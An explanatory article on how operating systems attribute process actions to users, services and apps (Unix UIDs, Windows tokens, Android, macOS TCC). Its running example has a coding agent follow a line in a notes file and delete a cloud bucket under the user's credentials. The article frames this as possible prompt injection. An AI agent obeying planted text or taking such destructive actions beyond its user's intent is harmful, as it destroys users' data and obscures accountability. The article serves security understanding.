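# Who is behind a running process: attributing actions to users, services, remote actors, programs and AI agents

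## Who or what is "behind" a running process?

A computer runs many programs at once, and its operating system has to keep them apart and decide what each may access. To do this, it attaches an identity to every running program, usually that of a person or service with an account on the machine. Anyone who later wants to know who deleted a file or sent a message starts with this identity, but it is often a poor guide. Alice's name may appear in the record because somebody else has her password, or because a program on her laptop did something she never asked for. Attribution means establishing who or what was behind an action. It is an old problem in computer security, made harder by AI agents, in which a language model connected to tools chooses and carries out actions towards a goal.

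### Processes, accounts and principals

A program is a file of instructions. When someone runs it, the operating system creates a process, which is a running instance of the program. Each process has its own memory and an identity label that the operating system keeps. Opening the same editor twice may create two processes, and neither can read the other's memory. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, traces this kind of isolation to the first time-sharing systems of the 1960s.

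The label on a process points to an account, which is the identity whose permissions the process uses. A permission allows one particular form of access, such as reading a file but not changing it. Many accounts belong to people, while others, called service accounts, exist for software such as a database or a mail server. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act under an account's identity. The system checks the credential but does not directly verify who is using it.

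Security researchers use the broader word "principal" for whatever can receive permissions and bear responsibility. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal need not be one human being. The tutorial's glossary has an entry for a principal that several individuals share, and Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, lists people, groups, machines and programs. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, count even a communication channel as a principal. One person can also be several principals, as when an administrator has one account for reading mail and a more powerful one for repairs.

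Saltzer and Schroeder also note in their definition of "user" that people use the word imprecisely to mean the individual accountable for some identifiable set of activities. Much of the trouble with attribution comes from this imprecision.

### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

When a process tries to delete a file, a part of the system usually called a guard or reference monitor decides whether to allow it. This decision requires authentication, which answers the question "Who said this?", as Lampson and colleagues put it, and authorisation, which determines whether that principal may delete the file. Lampson adds auditing, which means recording the guard's decisions so that somebody can later work out what happened and why.

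Attribution draws on audit records, but it requires more information than the guard needs. The guard only has to match a request to a principal on its list. If Alice may delete a file and the request arrives with her password, the guard correctly allows it, even if a thief typed the password. It would then be false to conclude that Alice deleted the file, and the audit record cannot correct that error if it contains only the name the guard used.

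The distinction matters because, as Lampson argues, people won't pay for locks good enough to rely on alone. Houses are easy to break into, but the risk of punishment deters burglars. He concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention. Punishment requires identifying the right person. Repair also depends on identifying the cause, since a new password helps if the old one was stolen but not if a script was faulty.

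### Three questions about one process

"Who is behind this process?" bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

- Who launched it? The launcher is the person or process that started it.
- Whose account does it use? The account determines which permissions apply.
- Who requested this action? The requester is the principal on whose behalf the process does one particular thing.

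When a person types a command at a keyboard, all three lead to that person, which is probably why everyday language has no separate words for them. In other ordinary situations, the three differ.

| Situation | Launcher | Account | Requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice types a command | Alice, through her command shell | Alice's | Alice |
| A nightly backup runs | A scheduling program | A service account | The administrator who set the schedule |
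| A web server answers a visitor | The startup program, when the machine booted | The web server's service account | The visitor |
| A thief logs in remotely with Alice's password | The thief, through the remote-login service | Alice's | The thief |
| Alice's editor starts its own update checker | The editor | Alice's | The editor's maker, or arguably Alice |

A single web server process may answer hundreds of visitors in a minute, while its launcher and account stay the same. The requester can therefore change from one action to the next, so no label that the operating system fixes when the process starts can identify the requester. The server program has to keep track of its visitors itself. If it doesn't, a visitor may get the server to use permissions that the visitor lacks, a failure known as the confused deputy.

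With the stolen password, the launcher and the requester are the same person, but the account belongs to someone else. Nobody is asking for the backup when it runs at two in the morning. Its requester is whoever set up the schedule, perhaps years ago, and that person may have since left the company.

There is no clear answer to who is behind the update checker. Alice installed the editor, so one could say that she requested everything it does, but she may not know that the update checker exists. A complete list of the machine's processes would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what installing a program commits a person to.

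### A deleted storage bucket

A longer chain shows how the three answers come to differ. Alice, a developer, gives the coding agent on her laptop a vague but reasonable job.

1. Alice asks the agent to tidy a project and remove what the team no longer needs.
2. The agent reads a file of notes in the project folder. One line advises running the build script with its "clean" option before any reorganisation.
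3. The agent starts a command shell, which runs the build script.
4. The script calls a command-line tool for the company's cloud provider.
5. The tool finds Alice's saved cloud key and uses it to take on a cloud role, a set of permissions that several principals may borrow for a limited time. This role allows changes to the project's storage.
6. The tool sends a request to delete a storage bucket, which is a named container for files in the cloud. The bucket and its contents disappear.

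Every access check may have worked as designed. Alice's account is allowed to run the script, her key is allowed to take on the role, and the role is allowed to delete the bucket. These actions leave a set of logs. The ones described here are invented, but each contains what such a layer would plausibly record.

If Alice's employer has turned on process auditing, the laptop's log shows the shell, the script and the cloud tool starting within a few seconds of each other. Each entry includes the time, the process number, the parent's process number and the account name "alice". The entries identify the local account and, if none is missing, the launcher: the script started the tool, the shell started the script, and the agent that Alice had opened that morning started the shell. They don't identify the requester. If Alice had run the script by hand, the entries for the script and the tool would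 be the same except for the times and process numbers, and only the entries further up the chain would otherwise differ.

The agent's own transcript is the best evidence about the requester. It contains Alice's sentence, the text of the notes and the command that the agent issued, in that order. The order does not prove that the line in the notes led the model to choose the command. Unless the script printed the details, the transcript also does not show which program sent the deletion or which cloud role that program used. And since the agent runs under Alice's account, other programs under the same account could probably alter the transcript.

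The build script prints a few lines, such as "removing old artefacts" and then "done". A reader can't answer any of the three questions from these lines.

The cloud provider's audit log has two relevant entries. The first shows that Alice's key was used to assume the role at 14:32:07. The second shows that a session under that role deleted the bucket two seconds later from the laptop's network address, and it includes the tool's name and version. These entries identify the account exactly. They don't identify the launcher, because the provider received a network request without a list of the processes that led to it. They don't identify the requester either, which is easy to miss because "Alice" in this log means Alice's key.

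An investigator can match these records by time and address. This works well on a laptop with little activity, but it becomes guesswork when two copies of the agent run at once or when twenty developers use one key on a shared build machine. In his lecture slides *Understanding Authentication and Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Reiter illustrates the difficulty with a much shorter chain, in which an application on a workstation requests data from a file server. He asks whether the request is "from" the user, the workstation, the application or all of them.

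Even with perfect matching, people can disagree about who requested the action. Alice said "tidy" but may not have meant cloud storage. A colleague wrote the line in the notes, possibly when the bucket held only test data. Somebody else wrote the delete command into the script. If a stranger instead added the line to the notes to steer the agent, this is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as material but follows it as if its user had written it.

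Alice's setup is common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, describes installing agents locally with the user's own credentials and permissions. It warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user and undermines non-repudiation, the property that a person cannot credibly deny an action recorded as theirs. The possible damage it mentions includes the deletion of entire datasets or codebases. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that investigators may be unable to determine whether the human or the agent was responsible. Its members reported AI agents in insurance that make claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters. These practitioner accounts give no figures on how often this happens, but they describe the same gap as Alice's cloud log.

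### What time-sharing took for granted

The habit of treating a process's account as the person behind it comes from time-sharing, in which one computer divides its time among many people at terminals. According to *Protection* (Lampson, 1971), the original purpose of protection on these machines was to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others. A user might destroy somebody else's data, copy it without permission, or hog the machine until it was useless to everyone. Since the danger came from other users, it was natural to design protection to separate users from one another. The Compatible Time-Sharing System at MIT, one of the first with such protection, controlled access by the name a user gave at login.

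The shortcut caused few problems in that setting. Lampson later recalled systems with a few dozen users at most, all from one organisation, running programs written in-house or by a handful of vendors. The launcher, the account holder and the requester were nearly always the same person. Reiter notes that the source of a request is easy to find on a centralised system, where every request passes through one operating system that records a responsible principal for each process. But treating that principal as the author of everything the process does means assuming that programs do what their user wants.

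Researchers at the time knew that this was a simplification. Lampson wrote in the same paper that the reasons for protection are just as strong if the word "user" is replaced with "program". Saltzer and Schroeder include the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program work on data without being able to release it. Lampson also sketched an idealised system in which each process has its own unforgeable identity. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, because the system puts the sender's number in front and the sender cannot change it. The number reliably identifies the process that sent the message, but if that process is passing on a request from someone else, it doesn't identify who made the request.

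By the late 1990s the assumption was clearly in doubt. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency argued in *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998) that even a careful and knowledgeable person on a single-user machine was no longer safe from malicious code. The distinction between data and code was disappearing, so a program could arrive inside what looked like a document, without the user deciding to install it. It could then act without the user's approval or knowledge.

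Lampson describes a class of failure in which a bad agent gives bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", and the instructions can pass through several layers of such programs. By a bad agent he means a careless or hostile person or program, so the failure does not require malice. Alice's build script and cloud tool fit this description well because both followed the instructions they were given.

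Mainstream systems still normally start a new process with the account of the process that launched it, which Unix records as a user ID and Windows records in an access token. Loscocco and colleagues objected that Windows NT did not limit inherited privileges according to how trustworthy the new program was. If Alice ran a script from a stranger, it could start with the same privileges as an editor she had used for years.

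## How do Unix and Windows record whose process it is?

A new process inherits the identity of the process that launched it, so Alice has to prove who she is only once, at login. Unix and Windows keep different information about what happens after login, so an investigator can learn different things from each.

### Fork, exec and inheritance on Unix

Unix starts a program in two steps. The first, fork, copies a running process, called the parent, to create a child. *fork(2)* (Linux man-pages project, 2026) describes the child as an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of exceptions, such as its own process number and a parent number that identifies the original. The second step, exec, replaces the program inside the child with another. When Alice types the name of a build script, her command shell forks, and for a moment there are two nearly identical shells. The child then executes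 the script and stops being her shell.

Unix identifies each account by a number, the user ID or UID, and Alice's is 1000. The project's page *credentials(7)* (2025) explains that a child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs at the fork. Exec normally leaves the user IDs unchanged. Neither step requires Alice's approval for the new program to act as her.

The first process in Alice's session gets the UID 1000 from the login program. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, 2008) describes how that program creates a process for the user and writes the user's UID and groups into it. Every process Alice starts from there inherits them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has no separate representation of Alice as a person; in the paper's words, "The kernel doesn't deal with users; it deals with processes."

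A process keeps its number through exec, so one number in a process log can stand for several programs in turn. Suppose Alice's build script ends by using exec to replace itself with the cloud tool, instead of starting the tool as a child. The tool keeps the script's process number, its parent is the shell that started the script, and the script no longer appears in the list of running processes.

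Scripts are easy to miss for another reason. The manual page *execve(2)* (2017) explains that the kernel runs the interpreter named on a script's first line and passes it the script's filename as an argument. A log of program files without their arguments would therefore show only a shell where the build script ran. The name in a process list is even weaker evidence, because a process can change its own name. The UIDs are better evidence, because a process can change them only in ways the kernel allows.

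### Real, effective and saved user IDs

Strict inheritance would make some ordinary jobs impossible. Tsafrir and colleagues give the example of a Mahjongg game with a shared high-score file. The game has to update the file when a player earns a place, but if every player could write to it, anyone could cheat.

Dennis Ritchie's solution was the setuid bit, a mark on a program file that makes the program run with the permissions of the file's owner. Bell Laboratories filed for a patent on it in 1973 and received it in 1979, according to Chen, Wagner and Dean, in *Setuid Demystified* (2002). A program with this bit acts for one account while somebody else has started it, so a Unix process has three user IDs:

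- The real UID identifies the owner of the process, usually whoever started it.
- The effective UID is the one the kernel uses in most access decisions.
- The saved UID stores an earlier effective UID so that the process can return to it.

Suppose Alice, whose UID is 1000, runs the program that changes passwords. Its file belongs to root, the all-powerful account with UID 0, and has the setuid bit, so the process starts with a real UID of 1000 but effective and saved UIDs of 0. It can give up root's power temporarily by changing its effective UID to 1000 and keeping 0 as its saved UID. To give it up permanently, it has to change the saved UID too, so that none of the three is 0.

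The real UID is not a protected record of who started a process. In the password program, it does identify the user who launched it, while the effective UID identifies the account whose permissions apply. But a process running as root can set its real UID to any value, and Chen and colleagues found that even an ordinary process on Linux or Solaris could always swap its real and effective UIDs. For example, the sudo command, which lets a permitted user run something as root, starts like the password program, with Alice's number as its real UID. Before it runs the command she asked for, it normally sets all three UIDs to 0, so the command's user IDs do not identify Alice.

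A process's powers depend on its supplementary groups and open files as well as its effective UID. The setuid bit does not change supplementary groups, so a setuid program may act with its owner's user ID and its invoker's groups, which Tsafrir and colleagues call a "split personality". Files that a process has opened also stay open across exec by default, so a program can read from a file that its current UID would not allow it to open if an earlier program in the same process opened it.

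### What "Setuid Demystified" found

Programs change their UIDs through a few system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Chen and colleagues compared four of these calls on Linux 2.4.18, Solaris 8 and FreeBSD 4.4. They first read the kernels' source code, but found this laborious and easy to get wrong, so they wrote a program to test the calls exhaustively.

Their program creates a child process and sets its real, effective and saved UIDs to one combination. The child makes one system call and reports the resulting combination. Repeating this for every combination and call produces a finite state automaton, which maps all the states a process can be in and the calls that move it between them.

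Three 32-bit UIDs have 2^96 possible combinations, too many to try. The source code showed that the calls only compare UIDs with each other or with zero, copy them, or set them to zero, so user 100 and user 200 behave in the same way. If a program only switches between root and one ordinary user, each of its three UIDs has two possible values, which gives 2^3 = 8 states. The program that built the models took a few seconds.

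The models showed that setuid, the most widely standardised call, behaved differently on different systems. Suppose user 100 starts a program that runs with user 200's permissions. The program's real UID is 100, and its effective and saved UIDs are 200. It calls setuid(100) to give up user 200's permissions.

| System | Real UID afterwards | Effective UID afterwards | Saved UID afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
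| FreeBSD 4.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linux 2.4.18 and Solaris 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

On Linux and Solaris, the program can still switch back to user 200. If its effective UID had been 0 at the start, the same call would have changed all three UIDs. The call returns the same success code in both cases, so a programmer can't tell from the code which one happened. Chen and colleagues recommended using setresuid instead, which sets each UID explicitly and changes either all of them or none.

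"Setuid Demystified" also reports errors in the official manuals and a bug in the Linux kernel. Linux has a fourth number, the filesystem UID, which it uses for file access and which normally follows the effective UID. Because of the bug, a certain sequence of calls could leave the filesystem UID at 0 after a process had removed 0 from its real, effective and saved UIDs. Someone writing a program for several kinds of Unix might not know that the filesystem UID existed.

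This kind of confusion had already caused security holes. The mail program sendmail 8.10.1 started with root's permissions and used setuid to drop them before doing anything risky for a user. On Linux before version 2.2.16, a malicious user could first switch off a kernel flag that setuid depended on. Setuid then changed only the effective UID but still reported success, so an attacker who took control of sendmail could restore root from the saved UID. Sendmail 8.12.0 used a special group instead of root, but it had the same problem with group IDs.

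A log that recorded only effective UIDs would have listed such a sendmail process under the ordinary user, even though the process could still switch back to root.

The problem outlasted the old versions compared in 2002. Six years later, Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new example and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. They also pointed out that the safer functions Chen and colleagues had proposed ignored supplementary groups. The current Linux manual page *setuid(2)* (2025) still describes the call as "not quite compatible" with the version in 4.4BSD, the system from which FreeBSD descends.

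### The Linux login UID

Because sudo removes Alice's number from the three ordinary UIDs, Linux keeps a separate login UID for auditing. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid* (2023) describes the component that sets it, which is part of Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM), a collection of components that Linux programs use to log people in. The component belongs in what the manual calls entry points, such as the text login program, the graphical login screen and the remote-login service sshd. When one of them sets the login UID, the kernel also assigns an audit session number, which distinguishes two logins by the same person. Child processes inherit both numbers.

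This audit session number is different from the "session ID" described in *credentials(7)*, which groups processes that share a terminal. A program can start a new session of that kind at any time without changing the audit number.

Sudo changes the ordinary UIDs but not the login UID, so a process started through sudo still carries the original login. This depends partly on correct configuration. The Linux-PAM documentation warns administrators not to add the component that sets the login UID to sudo or su, another command for switching accounts, because it would overwrite the original login with the account the user had just switched to. Root can normally change a login UID too, although an administrator can tell the kernel to lock it once it is set. Without that lock, the login UID is good evidence of which ordinary user was responsible, but weaker evidence if an attacker already has root.

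A service that starts at boot has no login UID because it descends from init, the first process on the machine, with no login in between. The audit log shows its login UID as "unset" or as 4294967295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits.

Restarting the service by hand can change this. On an older system, Alice might become root and run the startup script from her own shell. The service would inherit her login UID and keep it for as long as it ran, which would be misleading when it answered requests from strangers. On a system that uses the service manager systemd, she does much the same thing by asking systemd to restart the service, but the new process has no login UID because it descends from systemd.

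Linux-PAM includes the schedulers crond and atd among the entry points, so a job that Alice scheduled for 2 a.m. can have her login UID even if she isn't logged in at the time. The login UID identifies the account for which an entry point opened a session, whether or not anyone logged in.

If Alice's laptop runs Linux, four of its processes might look like this. The number 113 stands for the database's own service account.

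| Process | Real UID | Effective UID | Login UID | Parent process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's shell | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Her terminal program |
| A command she runs through sudo | 0 | 0 | 1000 | sudo |
| A database started at boot | 113 | 113 | unset | init |
| Her coding agent | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Alice's shell |

The login UID serves its intended purpose in the second row, where it connects a root process to Alice. In the last row it adds nothing, because the agent has the same three UIDs as her shell. The audit session number is also the same, since the agent started within the same login. If sudo lets the agent run a command without asking for a password, that command's row will look the same as the second one, and only the parent process will differ.

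### The Windows access token

Windows keeps a process's identity in a kernel object called an access token. Four parts of it matter most here.

- The account's security identifier, or SID, is a long number that plays the role of the Unix UID.
- The groups are a list of further SIDs, each of which may bring permissions with it.
- The privileges are rights to do certain things to the system as a whole, such as loading a driver or inspecting other accounts' processes.
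- The logon ID is the number of the logon session to which the token belongs.

When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the SIDs in the program's token with the file's access list. A new process receives a copy of its parent's token unless the program that creates it supplies a different one. A single thread can temporarily use another token, which Windows calls impersonation.

The logon ID resembles the Linux audit session number, but it doesn't stay the same when a user starts a program under another account. Suppose Alice uses the runas command to start a program under a colleague's account. Windows creates a new logon session for the colleague, and the program's token contains the new logon ID. On Linux, the login UID would still identify Alice, but the Windows token has no equivalent field. An investigator therefore can't trace the program back to her from its token alone,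 though Windows can record in the event log that a process in her session used the colleague's credentials.

On Windows, a program run with administrator rights usually keeps the SID of the user who started it. If Alice is an administrator, Windows ordinarily prepares two tokens when she logs on, a limited one for everyday programs and a full one that it holds back. When she approves the permission prompt, the new program gets the full token, which still has her SID. On Linux, sudo would have replaced her user ID with root's. If Alice isn't an administrator and has to type someone else's password at the Windows prompt, the program runs under that person's account. Microsoft's newer "administrator protection" mode instead runs elevated programs under a separate account that Windows manages.

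### Joining a process to a logon

Each logon session has a type, which describes how it began. Windows records the type as a number in the logon event.

| Type | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Interactive | Alice types her password at the laptop |
| 3 | Network | Another computer opens a shared folder on the laptop |
| 4 | Batch | A scheduled task runs under her account |
| 5 | Service | Windows starts a service under its assigned account |
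| 9 | New credentials | A program keeps her identity locally but uses other credentials on the network |
| 10 | Remote interactive | Someone connects through Remote Desktop |

The logon type can distinguish Alice from a thief who has her password. If the thief connects through Remote Desktop, the new session has Alice's account SID, but the logon event shows type 10 and usually the network address of the thief's computer. The type doesn't help if the thief runs malware inside a session Alice opened herself, because the malware inherits her token without a new logon.

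After a type 9 logon, two correct logs can show different accounts for the same process. The laptop records the process under Alice's account, while a file server that the process contacts records the account whose credentials it received. An investigator who sees only the server's log may never learn that the process belonged to Alice's session.

An investigator can find out how a process's session began by joining two events in the Windows security log. Event 4624 records a successful logon, and event 4688 records the creation of a process. An administrator must turn on process creation auditing, and a separate setting determines whether event 4688 includes the full command line.

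Suppose Alice's laptop runs Windows. The log contains a process-creation event for the cloud tool at 14:32:06, with her account name and the logon ID 0x5A3F1. The investigator searches back for a logon event with the same ID and finds a type 2 logon at 08:57 with no remote address. The cloud tool therefore ran in a session that began at the laptop's keyboard.

A process event can be matched to a logon event by logon ID only on the same computer and within the same period between restarts, because logon IDs are unique only within those limits. The process event records the identity of the creating process, and Windows adds a second identity if the new process runs under a different logon. For a program started with runas, the second identity is the one to use to find the new program's own session. An administrator's two tokens belong to two different sessions, and a field in the logon events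 links them.

Even a perfect join does little to distinguish Alice's actions from her agent's. Both use the session that began at 08:57, as do her editor, her browser and the cloud tool. Investigators can rule out a remote logon as the origin of the session, but they can't tell which program in it initiated the bucket's deletion.

### Service hosts and built-in accounts

Many Windows services are libraries and need a host process to run in, usually a copy of svchost.exe. One host can contain several services, which then share a process number and a token. If one of them opens a suspicious network connection, you can't tell which service was responsible from a log of process numbers and accounts.

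Microsoft reduced this problem in Windows 10 version 1703, released in 2017. On desktop machines with more than 3.5 GB of memory, most services now run in their own host process instead of sharing one. Every host process still has the program name svchost.exe, so an investigator needs the command line or a separate list of services to tell them apart.

Service accounts, like hosts, can obscure which service a process belongs to. Windows has three built-in service accounts, LocalSystem, LocalService and NetworkService, and each has the same logon ID on every machine. That ID identifies a session that the operating system created for itself and that many unrelated services share. Windows can add a SID for an individual service to a token, so that access lists can distinguish services running under the same account, but a log that shows only the account name loses this distinction.

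More information is lost when a service contacts another computer. On a company network, services running as LocalSystem or NetworkService normally identify themselves with the computer's own account. The other computer's log then contains the name of Alice's laptop, and its administrator cannot tell from that name which service made the request or whether a person asked for it.

### Why the parent process number is weak evidence

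On both systems, the parent process number is the obvious way to tell Alice's agent apart from Alice. It is reliable at the moment one process creates another in the ordinary way, but becomes less reliable over time.

On Unix, a parent can exit before its child does. According to *getpid(2)* (2026), the kernel then assigns the child a new parent, either init or a "subreaper", a process that has registered to adopt orphans. Suppose the agent opens a shell, the shell starts a background program that watches the project for changes, and the shell exits. An hour later, the watcher's parent may be init or the service manager for Alice's account. Someone who looks only at the current process list could take the watcher for an ordinary background service. This can happen without any attempt to deceive, because many long-running programs detach from their parents this way. The parent's ID is also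 hidden if the parent is in a different PID namespace, a separate numbering of processes that containers use. The child then gets 0 as its parent's ID.

Windows keeps the original parent's process ID in a child's record after the parent exits, rather than assigning the child a new parent. Windows can later give the same ID to an unrelated process, which may then appear to be the child's parent. Comparing start times catches this error, because a parent must start before its child.

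Linux also reuses process numbers. The traditional default limit is 32,768, though many current 64-bit systems raise it to about four million. A large software build can start thousands of processes in a few minutes, so a busy machine soon reaches the lower limit. To identify a process reliably, an investigator needs to know the computer, the boot session, the process number and the start time.

Windows also lets a program name another process as the parent of one it creates, provided the program has sufficient access to that other process. Windows does this itself when Alice approves a request for administrator rights. A system service creates the elevated program but names the program that asked for the rights as the parent, which is probably more useful than naming the service. Attackers use the same feature to make malicious software appear to have been started by a harmless program.

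The process log on Alice's laptop records each process as it starts, along with its original parent's number. This avoids most of the problems that arise when processes exit and their numbers are reused. Who requested the process is still uncertain, because an agent can launch a shell for its own housekeeping or for a job Alice gave it.

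## How do Android and macOS identify the responsible app?

Unix and Windows accounts separate Alice from other users, but they don't separate her editor from her browser or her coding agent. A phone usually has one owner but runs programs from dozens of companies, so separating programs is more useful there than separating users. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang et al., 2011) describes how browsers and smartphone systems came to treat each app as a separate, possibly malicious principal with few permissions until the user grants more. Android does this by giving every app its own user ID. macOS still runs Alice's programs under one account but adds a privacy check that looks for the app responsible for each process.

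### One user ID per app

Android runs on the Linux kernel and uses Linux user IDs (UIDs) to tell apps apart. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, each app gets a unique UID and runs in its own process. On Alice's phone, a mail app might have the UID 10057 and a game 10083. The kernel then keeps the game out of the mail app's files with the same check that keeps users of a shared machine out of each other's files. However, *9.2. UID and Process Isolation*, part of the Android Open Source Project's rules for device makers, allows suitably signed apps to share a UID, so one UID can stand for several apps.

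Android apps exchange messages through Binder, which gives the receiver the sender's UID. The sender can't forge this UID. If the game asks for the phone's location, Android can check whether the user has granted UID 10083 the location permission, and refuse if not. Like the process number in Lampson's idealised system, the UID identifies only the sender, not another app that may have asked it to send the message.

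### Permission re-delegation

An app without a permission can sometimes do what the permission allows by sending a request to an app that has it. Felt and colleagues call this permission re-delegation, a special case of the confused deputy problem that Norman Hardy described in 1988. For example, the buttons in Android 2.2's Settings app sent messages to another part of the app, which switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off. That part accepted the same messages from any app, so a game with no permissions could use it to change those settings.

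To see how many apps were at risk of this, Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps in Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had a sensitive permission and an unprotected component that other apps could call in the background. They found 320 such apps (37%), including 11 of the 16 core apps.

An at-risk app may have no flaw, because its public component may never use the permission. The researchers therefore searched the code of the at-risk core apps for paths from a public entry point to a protected function, and wrote attacks to test them. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in 5 core apps, and every attack worked with no visible sign to the user. In one, an app could make the phone vibrate and sound an alarm until the user killed the clock app. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the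 flaws. The search tool missed some kinds of path, so those apps may have had more vulnerabilities. The researchers didn't test the popular apps this way, so the 37% can't be taken as the share of apps that are exploitable.

They also built a defence called IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces D's permissions to those that both apps hold:

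P′(D) = P(D) ∩ P(R)

If the game holds only the internet permission, Settings cannot control Wi-Fi while it handles the game's message. In a chain of apps, the last one keeps only the permissions they all share. The defence stopped every attack the researchers had found.

IPC Inspection would also have made it harder for legitimate apps to work together. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner app to read labels. The scanner already required the user's approval before doing anything sensitive. Beer Cloud would still have needed the camera permission, even though it never used the camera itself.

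These figures describe phones from 2011, and Google has tightened Android's security considerably since. The Android Open Source Project lists several changes between Android 5 and Android 10. The most relevant came with Android 9, which used additional kernel rules to put each app written for that version in its own SELinux sandbox. Such apps can no longer make their files readable by every other app, a practice that had caused both data leaks and confused deputies. Since Android 12, developers have also had to state whether certain components are open to other apps, which makes accidental exposure less likely. But an app that deliberately offers a service to other apps can still carry out a request it should have refused.

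### How Quire carried the whole chain

*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*, a 2012 conference paper, explains that Android's permission checks did not enforce a policy across a chain of apps. A service could check its immediate caller but could not determine which app had called that caller. In *Quire* (2011), Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues modified Android so that each request carried the list of apps behind it.

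In the paper's example, a malicious app with UID 1 doesn't have permission to learn the phone's location, but a trusted mapping app with UID 2 does. The location service has UID 3.

1. App 1 asks the mapping app for something that requires the location. The mapping app receives the request with the chain (1).
2. The mapping app asks the location service, which receives the chain (1, 2).
3. The service adds itself and has the system check every app in the chain (1, 2, 3).
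4. App 1 lacks the permission, so the service refuses.

On unmodified Android, the service would have received only UID 2 and supplied the location. Quire also let an app drop the earlier callers from the chain and act on its own authority. If the barcode scanner had done this after asking the user, Beer Cloud would not have needed the camera permission.

On a Nexus One phone, tracking one call added a small delay of about 70 microseconds, which was 21% of the time for a call that did nothing else. Tracking a chain of ten apps added about a millisecond. Developers using the prototype also had to mark each function that should pass on the chain.

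A Quire chain is better suited to access control than to attribution. An app could put false names in the earlier part of the chain, which was just text that it passed along. Dietz and colleagues argue that an app had no reason to do this, since an extra name can only reduce what the request may do. But a malicious app with the location permission could add the name of an innocent app that also had it. The request would still succeed, and anyone who read the chain later might blame the innocent app.

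For stronger evidence, Quire let an app attach a code computed with a secret key, and a system service could check the code. In a demonstration payment system, the server could verify that a shopping app had written the purchase order and that the payment app had not altered it. Neither mechanism stopped a malicious app from misusing its own permissions on behalf of a partner app.

Android 12 later added attribution sources, which serve a similar purpose. An app that passes on a request for protected data can use one to name the app it is acting for.

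### How macOS finds the responsible app

The macOS privacy system is called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). It protects personal data such as calendars and the Documents folder, as well as devices such as the camera. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* explains that TCC can only add restrictions to ordinary file permissions, not override them. Its file restrictions apply even to processes running as root, according to *Files and Storage*, a forum page for developers by an Apple engineer.

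TCC records most decisions per app, but the process that asks for data may be only part of an app. For example, a photo app might start a separate helper program to import pictures. Apple wants the prompt to name the photo app and the decision to cover the whole app, so TCC looks for what Apple calls the responsible code. It generally follows the chain from child process to parent until it reaches an app. Command-line tools also depend on this, because they have no windows in which to ask for consent.

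The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* follows one such decision through the logs of macOS 10.14.

1. The author types a command in Terminal, the standard macOS app for running commands. The command shell, bash, starts ls, a tool that lists files, and points it at the calendar folder.
2. TCC's log entry lists ls as the program seeking access and Terminal as the responsible app.
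3. The access would come under Full Disk Access, a broad permission that a user can grant only in the system settings. Terminal doesn't have it, so TCC turns to the narrower calendar permission.
4. A window asks whether Terminal may use the calendar.
5. The author refuses, and ls reports an error.

After Terminal was given Full Disk Access and reopened, the same command worked without a prompt. In both cases, macOS made the decision for Terminal, not for ls or bash. The log still included the tool's name, so an investigator could learn more from it than from the permissions list in the settings.

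### An agent started in Terminal

If Alice starts her coding agent in Terminal, the same rule normally applies to the agent and everything it launches. Suppose she gave Terminal Full Disk Access a year ago to search her mail. The agent now has that access, and so does the build script it runs. If she never granted Full Disk Access, macOS will name Terminal in a prompt about the Documents folder, whether she or the agent issued the command.

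This complaint long predates coding agents. Bitsplitting's *Terminal Security Profiles* (2018) objected that to list your own mail files, you had to give the same access to everything you would ever run in Terminal. It proposed permissions for individual tools, or several Terminal profiles that macOS would treat as separate apps. The rule still applied in macOS 26.4, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), which advises against leaving Full Disk Access on for Terminal longer than necessary.

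macOS can treat an agent that runs inside another app as separate from that app. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a developer using the Claude agent in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, reports that the privacy database listed the agent's own program file, "claude", and not Xcode. But the developer couldn't find the agent in the system settings, and so couldn't correct its permissions there.

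TCC would probably not have prevented the deletion of Alice's storage bucket. Command-line cloud tools usually keep their keys in a hidden folder inside the user's home folder. The Eclectic Light Company's list of commonly protected locations doesn't include such folders, although Apple publishes no complete list. The tool could read the key because Alice's account could, and TCC doesn't control what happens at the cloud provider.

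### Where the chain breaks

Apple says that the heuristics macOS uses to find responsible code work reasonably well in most cases, but that a child process can break the link by doing something unusual, such as turning itself into a background service. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a developer complains that a Python program did not get the permissions of the app that launched it. An Apple engineer replied that macOS doesn't always trace responsibility as one might expect, but when he tried a similar arrangement on macOS 15.7.1, his child process could monitor input with its parent's permission. When another developer asked for the exact rule in *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, the same engineer declined to give it because the details were complex and subject to change.

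The rule can also produce an odd result when it works as designed. A developer at Qt, which makes programming tools, noticed that its editor, Qt Creator, was accumulating explanations of why it needed contacts, calendars and photos. Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* traces this to the programs that people wrote and tested in the editor. macOS held Qt Creator responsible for those programs because the editor had launched them. Two other editors, CLion and Visual Studio Code, had the same problem.

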